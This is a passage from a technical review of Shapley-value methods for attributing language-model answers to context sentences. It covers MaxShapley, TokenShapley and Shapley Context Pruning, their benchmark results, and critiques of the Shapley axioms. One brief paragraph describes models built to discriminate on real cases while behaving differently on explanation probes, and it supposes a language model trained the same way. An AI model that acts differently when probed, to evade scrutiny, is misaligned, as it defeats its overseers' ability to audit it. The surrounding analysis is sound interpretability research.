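The key points can include steps that the answer leaves out. One test question is about the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*. The judge listed two key points, that Shirley Temple played the part and that she served as Chief of Protocol of the United States, so a source that only identifies the actress also gets credit.

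Shapley values are additive, so a source's total Shapley value is the weighted sum of its Shapley values for the separate key points, and we only need to solve the game for one point. Suppose three sources support a point with scores of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. These scores divide the scale from 0 to 1 into three slices. The value of a set of sources is the total length of the slices that at least one source in the set reaches.

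Each slice is a separate game. The sources that reach it are interchangeable, so they share its length equally. A source that doesn't reach it is a null player and gets none of it.

| Slice | Length | Sources that reach it | Share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 | all three | 0.1 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 | the two best | 0.2 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 0.3 | the best | 0.3 |

The weakest source scores 0.1, the middle one 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and the best 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6. The scores sum to 1, the best support available.

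For $n$ sources sorted so that $s_1 \le \dots \le s_n$, with $s_0 = 0$, the source in position $r$ scores

$$\phi_r = \sum_{\ell=1}^{r} \frac{s_\ell - s_{\ell-1}}{n-\ell+1}.$$

Sorting the sources and adding up the shares takes on the order of $n \log n$ steps. The judge does nearly all the computation. With 20 sources and five key points, it makes 100 judgements, or 20 longer ones if it scores each source on all the points at once, instead of evaluating about a million coalitions.

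Under this rule, a second source that confirms a fully supported point adds nothing to the total. The researchers show how to reward confirmation while keeping the simple solution. If $t$ sources reach a slice, its value can be set to $1 + \lambda(t-1)$ times its length, for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and still be divided equally among them. With $\lambda = 1/2$, two sources that fully support a point score 0.75 each instead of 0.5. The researchers warn that this could reward copies or near-copies of the same evidence, which is partly why they prefer the original rule.

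The original rule still rewards some copying, which is a serious weakness in a method for deciding payments. Its value function is submodular, so a publisher can raise its total by posting the same page twice, as sellers can in data markets.

### How well judged support replaces the full calculation

The researchers tested the method on 295 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and MS MARCO, each with six sources. Two people marked which sources were relevant. GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, wrote the answers and acted as the judge.

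For comparison, they computed exact Shapley values for a value function that needed more computation. The model wrote a new answer from every subset of the sources, and the judge graded each answer as a whole, using a reference answer where the dataset had one.

On MuSiQue, *MaxShapley* used 5.4% as many tokens as this full calculation. The overlap between its top sources and the human labels was 0.88, where 1 means identical sets. KernelSHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for a similar overlap, and permutation sampling needed 15 to 20 times as many.

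The method finds the relevant sources well but only roughly reproduces the full calculation's ranking. Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings was above 0.5 on HotpotQA and MuSiQue and lower on MS MARCO. Without ties, a correlation of 0.5 means that three quarters of the pairs of sources are in the same order. KernelSHAP needed seven to nine times as many tokens to reach the same correlation on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and four times as many on MS MARCO.

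The full ranking is itself unreliable. In one case, two answers both called the writer Connie May Fowler a memoirist and named the same two books, but the judge gave one answer 0.3 and the other 1.0 in all ten runs. The model had written the higher-graded answer from the same sources as the other plus an irrelevant one, which therefore appeared to add 0.7. Grades like these may be why MaxShapley agreed with the human labels better than the full calculation did on HotpotQA and MS MARCO.

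MaxShapley avoids grading whole answers, but its scores depend on how the judge divides the answer into key points. In tests on 30 questions per dataset, skipping the step that removes repeated key points raised overlap with human labels from 0.76 to 0.89 on MuSiQue but lowered it from 0.78 to 0.73 on MS MARCO.

In the bridge example, suppose the judge lists two key points of equal weight, that Webb designed the bridge and that she was born in Norway. A gets half the credit, and B and C get a quarter each. If the judge lists the birthplace twice in different words, and the three points have equal weight, each sentence gets a third.

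MaxShapley's scores measure how well the sources support the answer (corroborative attribution), not how the language model's answer would change without them. The document naming Berlin as Germany's capital gets full credit even if the model would have answered correctly without it, while the sentence that led a model to give the husband's birthplace instead of the designer's should get little or none. The scores are therefore unsuitable for finding out why a model made a mistake, though support may well be the better thing to measure when deciding how to pay publishers.

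### Matching the words of the answer

*TokenShapley* compares a model's hidden states, which are lists of numbers that represent the text processed so far. For each context token, the method stores the hidden state for the words before that token, for example from the start of its sentence. To explain an answer token, it takes the hidden state for the question and the preceding part of the answer, then finds the context tokens whose stored states are closest.

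Suppose the model has written "Clara Webb was born in Norway" and we want to explain "Norway". In any coalition of context tokens, the $K$ nearest tokens vote for the next word, and closer tokens have more weight. The coalition has value 1 if "Norway" wins the vote and 0 otherwise.

A token can affect the vote only if it is among the $K$ nearest in the coalition. An algorithm from earlier work on nearest-neighbour classifiers uses this to count, for each coalition size, the coalitions in which a token would change the result, without listing them. Its running time is quadratic in the number of tokens, or linear when $K = 1$, the setting in all the experiments.

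With $K = 1$, a coalition has value 1 if its nearest token is "Norway". Suppose the two nearest tokens in the whole context are the "Norway" in B and the "Norway" in C. Whichever of the two joins the coalition first raises its value from 0 to 1, so each scores 1/2 and every other token scores 0.

Now suppose a guidebook sentence contains "Sweden" after even more similar words, which makes it the nearest token. Adding "Sweden" lowers the value from 1 to 0 when at least one "Norway" is already present, which happens in two thirds of the orders, so "Sweden" scores −2/3. The two "Norway" tokens score 1/3 each. The three scores sum to 0 because the matching procedure would predict "Sweden", even though the language model wrote "Norway".

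The method scores a sentence for a longer answer by adding up the scores over the answer's tokens and then over the sentence's tokens. The first sum is justified by additivity, but the second doesn't generally give the Shapley value of a game in which whole sentences are the players. If C mentioned Norway twice and B mentioned it once, and all three mentions were closer than any other token, each mention would score 1/3, so C would get 2/3 and B 1/3. With whole sentences as players, B and C would get 1/2 each.

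A context token can have a positive score only if it is identical to the answer token. Sentence A doesn't contain "Norway", so it can't score above 0 for that word, although it gets half of the 4 bits in the language model's own game. A sentence calling Webb "Norwegian" couldn't score above 0 either. The scores therefore show where the answer's words could have come from, but they miss sentences that support the answer without containing its words.

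The researchers tested the method on five datasets with small open models. Where the table gives a range or a pair of figures, the figures come from different models. The number after ContextCite is the number of ablations.

| Dataset | What the test measures | TokenShapley | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuoteSum | correct passage found | 91% to 93% | hidden-state similarity: 76% to 84% |
| Verifiability-Granular | correct passage found | 82% to 85% | hidden-state similarity: 62% to 71% |
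| KV Retrieval | correct entry found in a list | 100% | ContextCite (64): 100% |
| Natural Questions | match with labelled text, top five sentences | 0.417 | ContextCite (256): 0.412 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | fall in log-probability after deletion | 1.01 and 1.33 | ContextCite (64): 1.38 and 1.48 |

The headline accuracy gain of 11 to 23% is measured against the researchers' own rerun of hidden-state similarity, a simpler method that looks for the context tokens with the most similar hidden states. The gain is only about 2 percentage points on QuoteSum and 7 on Verifiability-Granular when measured against the results that the method's developers published for two of the models, which the researchers also quote.

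Only the test on CNN and Daily Mail articles measures how the answer changes when the chosen sentences are deleted. ContextCite did better than TokenShapley with 64 ablations, as expected, because it learns its scores from deletions. With eight, it did worse, scoring 0.88 to TokenShapley's 0.91. In news summaries, then, matching words are fairly good evidence of influence. The test is weaker evidence about questions like the one about the bridge, where the answer depends on connecting two facts.

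### A value function learned from labelled sentences

*Shapley Context Pruning* shortens a context before the language model reads it, so there is no answer yet to explain. A small network with about 3 million parameters computes the value of a set of sentences for a given question. It turns each sentence, together with the question, into a vector, adds the vectors, and computes the value from the sum. The value doesn't depend on the order of the sentences or on whether a pronoun has lost the name it refers to.

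The network learns from sentences that people have marked as supporting the correct answer. During training, the researchers estimate the Shapley values under the current network and penalise it whenever a supporting sentence's value isn't at least 0.15 higher than an unmarked sentence's. The trained network then replaces the language model in permutation sampling. With 50 random orders per question, it ranked the sentences for 612 questions in 2.5 seconds, excluding the time to compute the sentence embeddings.

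The next table compares its rankings with those of three other methods. BM25 scores sentences by the words they share with the question, while the cross-encoder and Provence are larger trained models. Each figure is the share of pairs in which a supporting sentence ranks above a non-supporting one, so guessing would give about 0.5.

| Dataset | Shapley Context Pruning | BM25 | Cross-encoder | Provence |
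|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.946 | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.744 |
| 2WikiMultiHop | 0.946 | 0.650 | 0.863 | 0.749 |
| FEVER | 0.927 | 0.808 | 0.840 | 0.878 |
| HotpotQA | 0.779 | 0.787 | 0.860 | 0.872 |
| MS MARCO | 0.773 | 0.680 | 0.881 | 0.766 |

The network leads on three datasets, comes second on MS MARCO and last on HotpotQA. Some of its lead probably comes from the fact that, by default, the researchers trained it on part of each dataset and tested it on another part, whereas they used ready-made versions of the two larger models.

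A better ranking didn't always lead to more correct answers. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.4 answered 53.3% of questions correctly from the full text. Accuracy fell to 44.1% when the network trained on MuSiQue removed about half of the text, compared with 46.3% for Provence and 46.6% for a version of the network trained on MS MARCO.

The researchers blame MuSiQue's labels, which mark whole paragraphs. The researchers therefore had to count every sentence in a marked paragraph as supporting, although usually only one or two were. The network learned to reproduce these labels and scored higher on the ranking test for doing so.

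On HotpotQA, the network ranked sentences worst of the four methods, but GPT-5.4 got 77.4% of questions right from its shortened texts, compared with 75.6% from Provence's. That gap is about 11 questions out of 612, and the researchers ran the question-answering tests only once, so it could be due to chance. On the much larger 2WikiMultiHop set, accuracy was 85.2% with the network's shortened texts, close to the 85.9% with full texts and well above the other methods.

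The researchers compared Shapley values with leave-one-out on a ten-sentence text they wrote about a painkiller. They asked for the current dose and who had issued it. Two sentences gave the new dose and two named the officer. The same network supplied the values for both methods.

| Sentences | Leave-one-out | Shapley estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two giving the new dose | 0 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.8 |
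| Two naming the officer | 0 and −0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| One withdrawing the old dose | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| One giving the old dose | −1 | −0.8 |
| Four unrelated | −0.1 to 0 | −0.1 to 0 |

Leave-one-out can't distinguish the four sentences that answer the question from the unrelated ones, but the Shapley estimates can. But this is only one text, and it was written to expose that weakness. On the HotpotQA and MS MARCO test sets, the two methods ranked sentences almost equally well, scoring 0.784 and 0.779 on HotpotQA and 0.773 each on MS MARCO. Leave-one-out was about twice as fast.

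Both methods gave the highest score to the sentence that withdraws the old dose, even though that sentence contains neither the new dose nor the officer's name. A language model could probably answer without it, since both parts of the answer appear twice in the text.

In another invented case, the network ranked the sentences of a conversation between scientists recording a volunteer's brain activity. The question was how to analyse the data. The network gave the highest scores to the order to stop the scan and the report that the volunteer was in distress, and it cut a sentence comparing two methods of analysis. The researchers suggest that it learned from MS MARCO to score sentences about actions higher than discussions of method. Shapley values computed from the network reflect that tendency, even if a language model would use the conversation differently.

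### The same axioms in a different game

The Shapley axioms apply to the attribution rule, and exact Shapley values satisfy them for any fixed value function that gives the empty set 0. *Shapley Context Pruning* is therefore mistaken when it warns that its learned value function "does not strictly satisfy all Shapley axioms". Its appendix states the uniqueness theorem for all games on a set of players, including the one defined by the trained network.

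Sampling causes a small violation of symmetry. With 50 random orders, two sentences that the network treats identically can get different estimates, though the estimates are equal on average. Sampling more orders fixes this without changing the network.

The axioms therefore hold for the substitute game, but they don't guarantee that its scores reflect the language model's behavior. For example, efficiency ensures that MaxShapley's scores add up to the total judged support, which may not equal the rise in the answer's probability.

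Two games can produce identical scores and still differ. Suppose we apply MaxShapley to the four sentences about the bridge, with full support for both key points, and scale the total to 4.

| Sentences shown (with or without D) | Language model's value | Judged support |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B, C or both | 1 | 2 |
| A with B, C or both | 4 | 4 |

Both games give A a score of 2, B and C a score of 1 each and D a score of 0. But A alone has half of the total value under judged support and none in the language model's game. Without C, A and B would each score 2 in the support game, while in the language model's game A would score 1.5 and B 2.5. The support game can't represent the synergy between A and B, because in that game adding a source to a set never raises the value more than adding it to a subset of that set.

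Additivity gives the exact relation between the two sets of scores. If $v$ is the language model's value function and $u$ is the substitute, then

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(u) + \phi_i(v-u).$$

The error in a sentence's score is its Shapley value in the game with value function $u - v$. In the bridge example these errors cancel. In general, if $u$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $v$ for every coalition, each score is within $2\varepsilon$ of the true one. Even with no sampling error, this bound guarantees the correct top $k$ sentences only if the true scores in positions $k$ and $k+1$ differ by more than $4\varepsilon$.

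The training of Shapley Context Pruning doesn't show how large $\varepsilon$ is, because the labels mark individual sentences and don't include the value of any coalition. Even the scale of the learned values is arbitrary, since multiplying them all by ten would leave the ranking unchanged and satisfy the training condition at least as well.

To check a substitute, one can run the language model on some random coalitions and compare its values with the substitute's, after putting both on the same scale. At 0.1 seconds per run, 50 coalitions take five seconds. One can also use the equation to correct the scores, by computing $\phi_i(u)$ exactly and adding an estimate of $\phi_i(v-u)$ from random orders. This needs fewer orders than estimating $\phi_i(v)$ directly if the contributions to $v-u$ vary less than those to $v$. In the bridge example, using judged support as the substitute halves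 the variance for B and C but leaves it unchanged for A.

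## Whether the axioms justify the values as an explanation

Shapley values satisfy the four axioms in any game, including one that misrepresents the language model, so satisfying the axioms is not enough to make them a good explanation. Defenders of Shapley values argue that, given a suitable value function, the axioms are reasonable conditions on how to divide its total, and only the Shapley value meets them all.

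### The case for the axioms

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, defend each axiom but later criticise how other researchers use the axioms. They think irrelevance and symmetry need little argument. They treat efficiency as part of the task, which is to account for the entire change in the model's output. They defend linearity by arguing that any list of scores treats the output as a sum of separate effects, so if the output is such a sum, the scores should equal those effects. If sentence A always added 3 bits and sentence B always added 1, whatever else the context contained, it would be hard to justify any scores other than 3 and 1.

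Naudot and colleagues similarly argue that Shapley-based methods are a reasonable choice for language models, because the principles are well established and intuitive and there is at least some evidence that people find the results useful.

Some researchers who accept the framework still give up an axiom. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) praises the control the axioms provide, but drops symmetry when we know one input causes another. It then averages only over orders in which the cause comes before its effect. If C's author had copied the birthplace from B, we would use only the orders in which B precedes C. A and B would score 2 bits each, and C would score 0.

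*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) says that a redundant input then has no effect on the other scores. That isn't true here if the permitted orders have equal weight, because A still gains half a bit from the copy, as it does under the ordinary Shapley value.

### Many value functions, each with its own Shapley values

The uniqueness theorem takes $v$ as given. Sundararajan and Najmi list several ways researchers have defined $v$ for the same kind of model. Some retrain the model without the missing inputs, some average its output over data that match the known inputs, and some replace each missing input with a fixed baseline value. These choices lead to different scores, and each set of scores satisfies the axioms for its own $v$.

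The axioms can hold for $v$ and still fail for the model. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, a model takes inputs $x$ and $y$ and returns $y^2$. The case to explain, $x = 5$ and $y = 5$, is very rare in the data. In all other cases, $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2, equally often, so the average output is about 2.5.

If $v$ is the average output over matching data, learning that $x$ is 5 identifies the rare case and raises the expected output to 25. Learning $y$ does the same. The two inputs therefore share the rise of 22.5 equally, although the model never uses $x$. The irrelevance axiom still holds, because $x$ changes $v$. The same thing happened in a linear model of diabetes that used only three of ten measurements. The seven unused measurements got nonzero scores when $v$ averaged over matching data, but zero when it used a fixed baseline.

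If a sentence never affects the model's output, deleting it never changes $v$, so it scores 0. If we instead filled each gap with text that fits the remaining sentences, such a sentence might get a nonzero score because its presence makes a helpful replacement more likely.

Sundararajan and Najmi recommend a fixed baseline and prove a uniqueness result for it using two extra axioms. One requires scores to stay the same when an input's units change. The other requires that if increasing an input never lowers the output, increasing it never lowers its score. These axioms matter for numerical inputs, where other methods can also satisfy the original four. For the function $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at the point (5, 1), with a baseline of zero, Shapley values are 170 and 46, whereas Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36. A sentence has no units and can't increase, so the extra axioms don't help us choose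 between deleting it, replacing it with a placeholder and blocking attention to it.

A related objection is that $v$ depends on inputs the model would not normally receive. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who built models that discriminated illegally on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial cases KernelSHAP creates, so that the explanations looked fair. Someone could presumably also train a language model to behave differently when its context has large gaps.

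*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that some sets of inputs shouldn't count, and *Feature Importance* (2023) questions why the axioms should refer to every subset. Language models are a relatively favourable case for using every subset, since a text with some sentences missing is often still an ordinary text. Leaving out the problematic subsets also weakens the justification, because the usual uniqueness proof no longer applies. SyntaxShap, for example, uses grammar to restrict its subsets and no longer satisfies the efficiency axiom.

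### Dividing money and explaining an answer

Additivity makes sense when the total is money. If two partners run two businesses together, we can add the profits and add each partner's shares. Kumar and colleagues doubt that adding two games means much when the games describe models. They quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". *Feature Importance* objects that there is no clear reason to expect importance to be additive, especially when inputs interact.

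For language models, this objection to additivity has a good answer, because additivity keeps a sentence's score for the whole answer consistent with its scores for the separate tokens. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes another use of additivity, where the scores from two datasets add up to the scores from the pooled data. We could similarly add a sentence's scores for several questions about one document. Readers who still doubt additivity can use Young's theorem, which doesn't assume it.

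Kumar and colleagues also consider a model that multiplies independent inputs that each average zero. If any input is unknown, the expected output is zero, so Shapley values divide the output equally among the inputs, whatever their sizes. With inputs of 100 and 0.01, the output is 1 and each input scores 1/2, although a small change to the second input would alter the output 10,000 times as much as the same change to the first.

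They present this as a problem with additivity, but symmetry and efficiency alone force the equal division. The example shows that Shapley values don't measure sensitivity to small changes. That limitation matters less for sentences, which are either present or absent. If a model needs three sentences to answer and any two are worthless without the third, equal credit seems right.

Efficiency is harder to defend, because people don't usually ask for a complete division of the causes. Kumar and colleagues draw on research showing that people explain why one thing happened instead of another. Shapley values normally compare a prediction with the average prediction, which may not correspond to any real case. Context attribution uses a more meaningful baseline, the no-context probability, which the model actually produces. In the bridge example, the scores explain why "Norway" has a probability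 of 1/2 instead of 1/32.

People also prefer some causes to others. Kumar and colleagues describe a beetle that grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. If it has both mutations, people tend to name the temperature as the explanation, because neither mutation was necessary. Kumar and colleagues argue that dividing the credit among all three conflicts with this preference.

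The beetle game has the same structure as the bridge example with right-or-wrong grades, so the temperature's Shapley value is 2/3 and each mutation's is 1/6. This ranking agrees with people's preference, so the conflict is smaller than it sounds. Leave-one-out agrees more closely with that preference because it gives the temperature all the credit.

*Feature Importance* raises the more basic question of what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. In the bridge example, A scores 2 bits, but adding A to a coalition always changes its value by either 0 or 3 bits. The score is an average of these changes, so it needn't match the effect of any actual change to the text.

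Whether scores satisfy efficiency is also a poor guide to whether their ranking is useful. Nguyen tested Integrated Gradients, which should satisfy efficiency, on a language model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The scores were often far from summing to the correct total, with a median error of 47% even in the most precise calculation. Yet when Nguyen removed tokens in order of their scores, the ranking did better than random on 91% of the targets. The size of the error correlated only weakly with the quality of the ranking (−0.26).

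### Choosing which sentences to keep

Amara and colleagues cite work by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) showing that the axioms can work against the goal of shortening a context by keeping the sentences with the highest Shapley values.

Suppose the answer is a year and country of birth. Two sentences state the year, and including one or both adds 6 bits. A third sentence states the country and adds 2.5 bits. By symmetry and efficiency, the two year sentences score 3 bits each, and the country sentence scores 2.5. If there is room for only two sentences, choosing those with the highest scores keeps both year sentences, for a total of 6 bits, although one year sentence and the country sentence would give 8.5.

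Synergy causes a different mistake. If we could keep only one sentence about the bridge and chose it by Shapley value, we would keep A, which is worth nothing alone, although B or C alone would be worth 1 bit.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes conditions that suit selection better. If two sentences have the same effect and the best set contains only one of them, replacing it with the other must give an equally good set, but the set need not contain both. Selection has no obvious equivalent of efficiency or additivity, however, and the remaining conditions don't single out one method.

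A simple alternative is to add one sentence at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the current set. This finds the best pair in both examples, but it can fail when no sentence is useful alone.

Huang and Marques-Silva make a stronger objection. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives cases in which irrelevant inputs have nonzero scores and relevant ones score 0. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

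The bridge example can show this with two more sentences:

- **H.** A plaque says that the bridge's designer was born in Norway.
- **J.** The plaque is full of mistakes.

Suppose we grade the output as right or wrong. The model always answers "Norway" when the context contains A and either B or C. Otherwise, it answers "Norway" only if the context contains H without J. The sets that guarantee the answer are A with B and A with C. H can't guarantee it, since J might also be present.

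| Sentence | Shapley value | In a minimal set that guarantees the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | yes |
| B | 0.13 | yes |
| C | 0.13 | yes |
| D | 0 | no |
| H | 0.38 | no |
| J | −0.20 | no |

H's score is almost three times B's, but all of it comes from coalitions without J, and J is in the actual text. The scores would mislead a reader who took them as a list of the model's reasons.

One reply is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this because earlier work justified Shapley values by saying that an input with no influence scores 0. But "no influence" there has to mean no effect on any coalition, and H affects some coalitions. The example therefore doesn't contradict the irrelevance axiom, though it shows that a high score is weak evidence that the answer depends on a sentence.

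This problem arises only when adding a sentence can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Otherwise, a sentence scores above 0 exactly when it belongs to a minimal set of sentences that produces the right answer.

### An impossibility theorem and its limits

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what someone who sees only the scores can conclude about a model. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over some baseline data. It is linear if, whenever a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

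The theorem has two main conditions:

1. The input can take a range of values around its current one, and the baseline data include values outside the neighbourhood that interests us.
2. The set of possible models is rich enough to include one with any chosen behaviour inside that neighbourhood and simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size generally meet this condition.

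Suppose we want to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as an output that rises with the input and one that falls. For any test based only on the scores, let specificity be the lowest probability of recognising the first kind, over all models that show it, and let sensitivity be the same for the second kind. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than guessing.

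With a single input, the score must equal the current output minus the average output over the baseline. We can leave the model unchanged near the current input and change it further away to produce any score we choose. A model whose output rises with the input near its current value can therefore have the same score as one whose output falls there.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used attribution scores to predict whether increasing an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler local methods, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data but not on images.

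The theorem as stated doesn't seem to cover deleting sentences. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to inputs with more than a few distinct values, but a sentence has only two states, present and absent. If the context has one sentence, its Shapley value is exactly the effect of deleting it, and there is no third state in which to alter the model.

But a similar problem arises with two or more sentences. The next table compares two copies of the same fact with two halves of a clue. Values are in bits.

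| Two sentences | Value of each alone | Value together | Shapley value of each | Loss from deleting one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Halves of a clue | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The scores are identical, but deleting one sentence has no effect in the first case and removes the whole value in the second. For any pair of scores and any chosen effect of deleting the first sentence, some value function produces both. Without further assumptions, we can't infer the effect of a deletion from the scores alone.

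This is a worst-case result, and real texts are more predictable. In the tests by Nematov and colleagues, Shapley values identified most of the documents whose joint removal did the most damage. But the worst case is a good reason not to rely on a single score for an important decision. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Values near zero can also result from effects that cancel out.

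Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task and then query the model directly. This can take many evaluations when the inputs are numerical. For example, checking whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark could take about 20,000. Testing the effect of deleting a sentence takes only one extra run.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are strongly correlated. The proof assumes that several equally good models rely on the inputs differently. The result would matter if we wanted a ranking that stayed the same after retraining, but it doesn't prevent us from explaining one fixed model's answer.

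### Scores for combinations of sentences

A single score per sentence can't show that sentence A is useful only with B or C. Interaction indices can, because they also score small sets of sentences. The Shapley–Taylor index for pairs gives each sentence its own Harsanyi dividend, which is its value alone, and divides the dividend of any larger set equally among the pairs inside it.

For the bridge, A gets 0 bits and B and C get 1 each. The pair A and B gets 2 bits, which is its own dividend of 3 plus a third of the −3 that belongs to all three sentences. A and C also get 2, while B and C get −2 because they repeat each other. The scores still add up to 4 bits.

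Faith-Shap instead extends the regression behind KernelSHAP. It fits a weight for each sentence and each pair, and requires the fitted model to give the correct value for the full context. The last column below is the sum of the squared errors over the six coalitions that contain one or two of the sentences A, B and C.

| Index | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
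| Shapley value | 2 | 1 | 1 | | | | 7 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 |

Faith-Shap predicts the values of these coalitions best, but it gives A half a bit for its separate effect even though A is worth nothing alone. Shapley–Taylor gets the separate effects right but predicts the pairs less well. Both are reasonable extensions of the Shapley value, so the original axioms don't determine how to score combinations.

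The number of scores also grows quickly. A 32-sentence article has 528 single sentences and pairs to score, and a 166-sentence one has 13,861. SPEX, which Kang, Butler and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the search manageable by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It writes $v$ as a sum of terms, one for each set of sentences. Each term's sign depends on whether an odd or even number of the set's sentences are present. SPEX then uses techniques from error-correcting codes to find the few large terms.

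SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs, and on long texts it predicted language models' outputs up to 20% more accurately than methods that score inputs separately. But it can need tens of thousands of model runs. ProxySPEX, a later method from the same group, needs about a tenth as many. It fits decision trees to the model's outputs and reads the interactions from the trees. This works because when several inputs interact in a language model, smaller groups of those inputs usually interact too. For example, if A, B and C interact, A usually also interacts with B and with C separately.

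### Which rule answers which question

Many of the objections concern people using Shapley values to answer a question that another calculation would answer better.

| Question | Suitable calculation | Answer for the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| What would happen if we deleted this sentence now? | leave-one-out | A: lose 3 bits; B, C or D: no change |
| How should we divide the total effect among the sentences? | Shapley value | A 2, B 1, C 1, D 0 |
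| Which sentences work together, and which repeat each other? | interaction index | A works with B and with C; B and C overlap |
| Which two sentences should we keep? | comparison of pairs | A with B or C, worth 4 bits |

A user who wants to repair a wrong answer will usually need the first or third of these calculations. Shapley values are suitable when there is a real total to divide, such as payments to publishers, or when a reader wants one summary of each sentence's effect across many possible contexts.

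People may not notice when a score doesn't measure what they want to know. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP scores represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. A 2019 experiment found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. In a third study, managers called a model useful because some of the inputs with high weights matched their intuitions about the business. All three studies predate context attribution, but a reader who sees a high score on the sentence they expected could easily make the same mistake.
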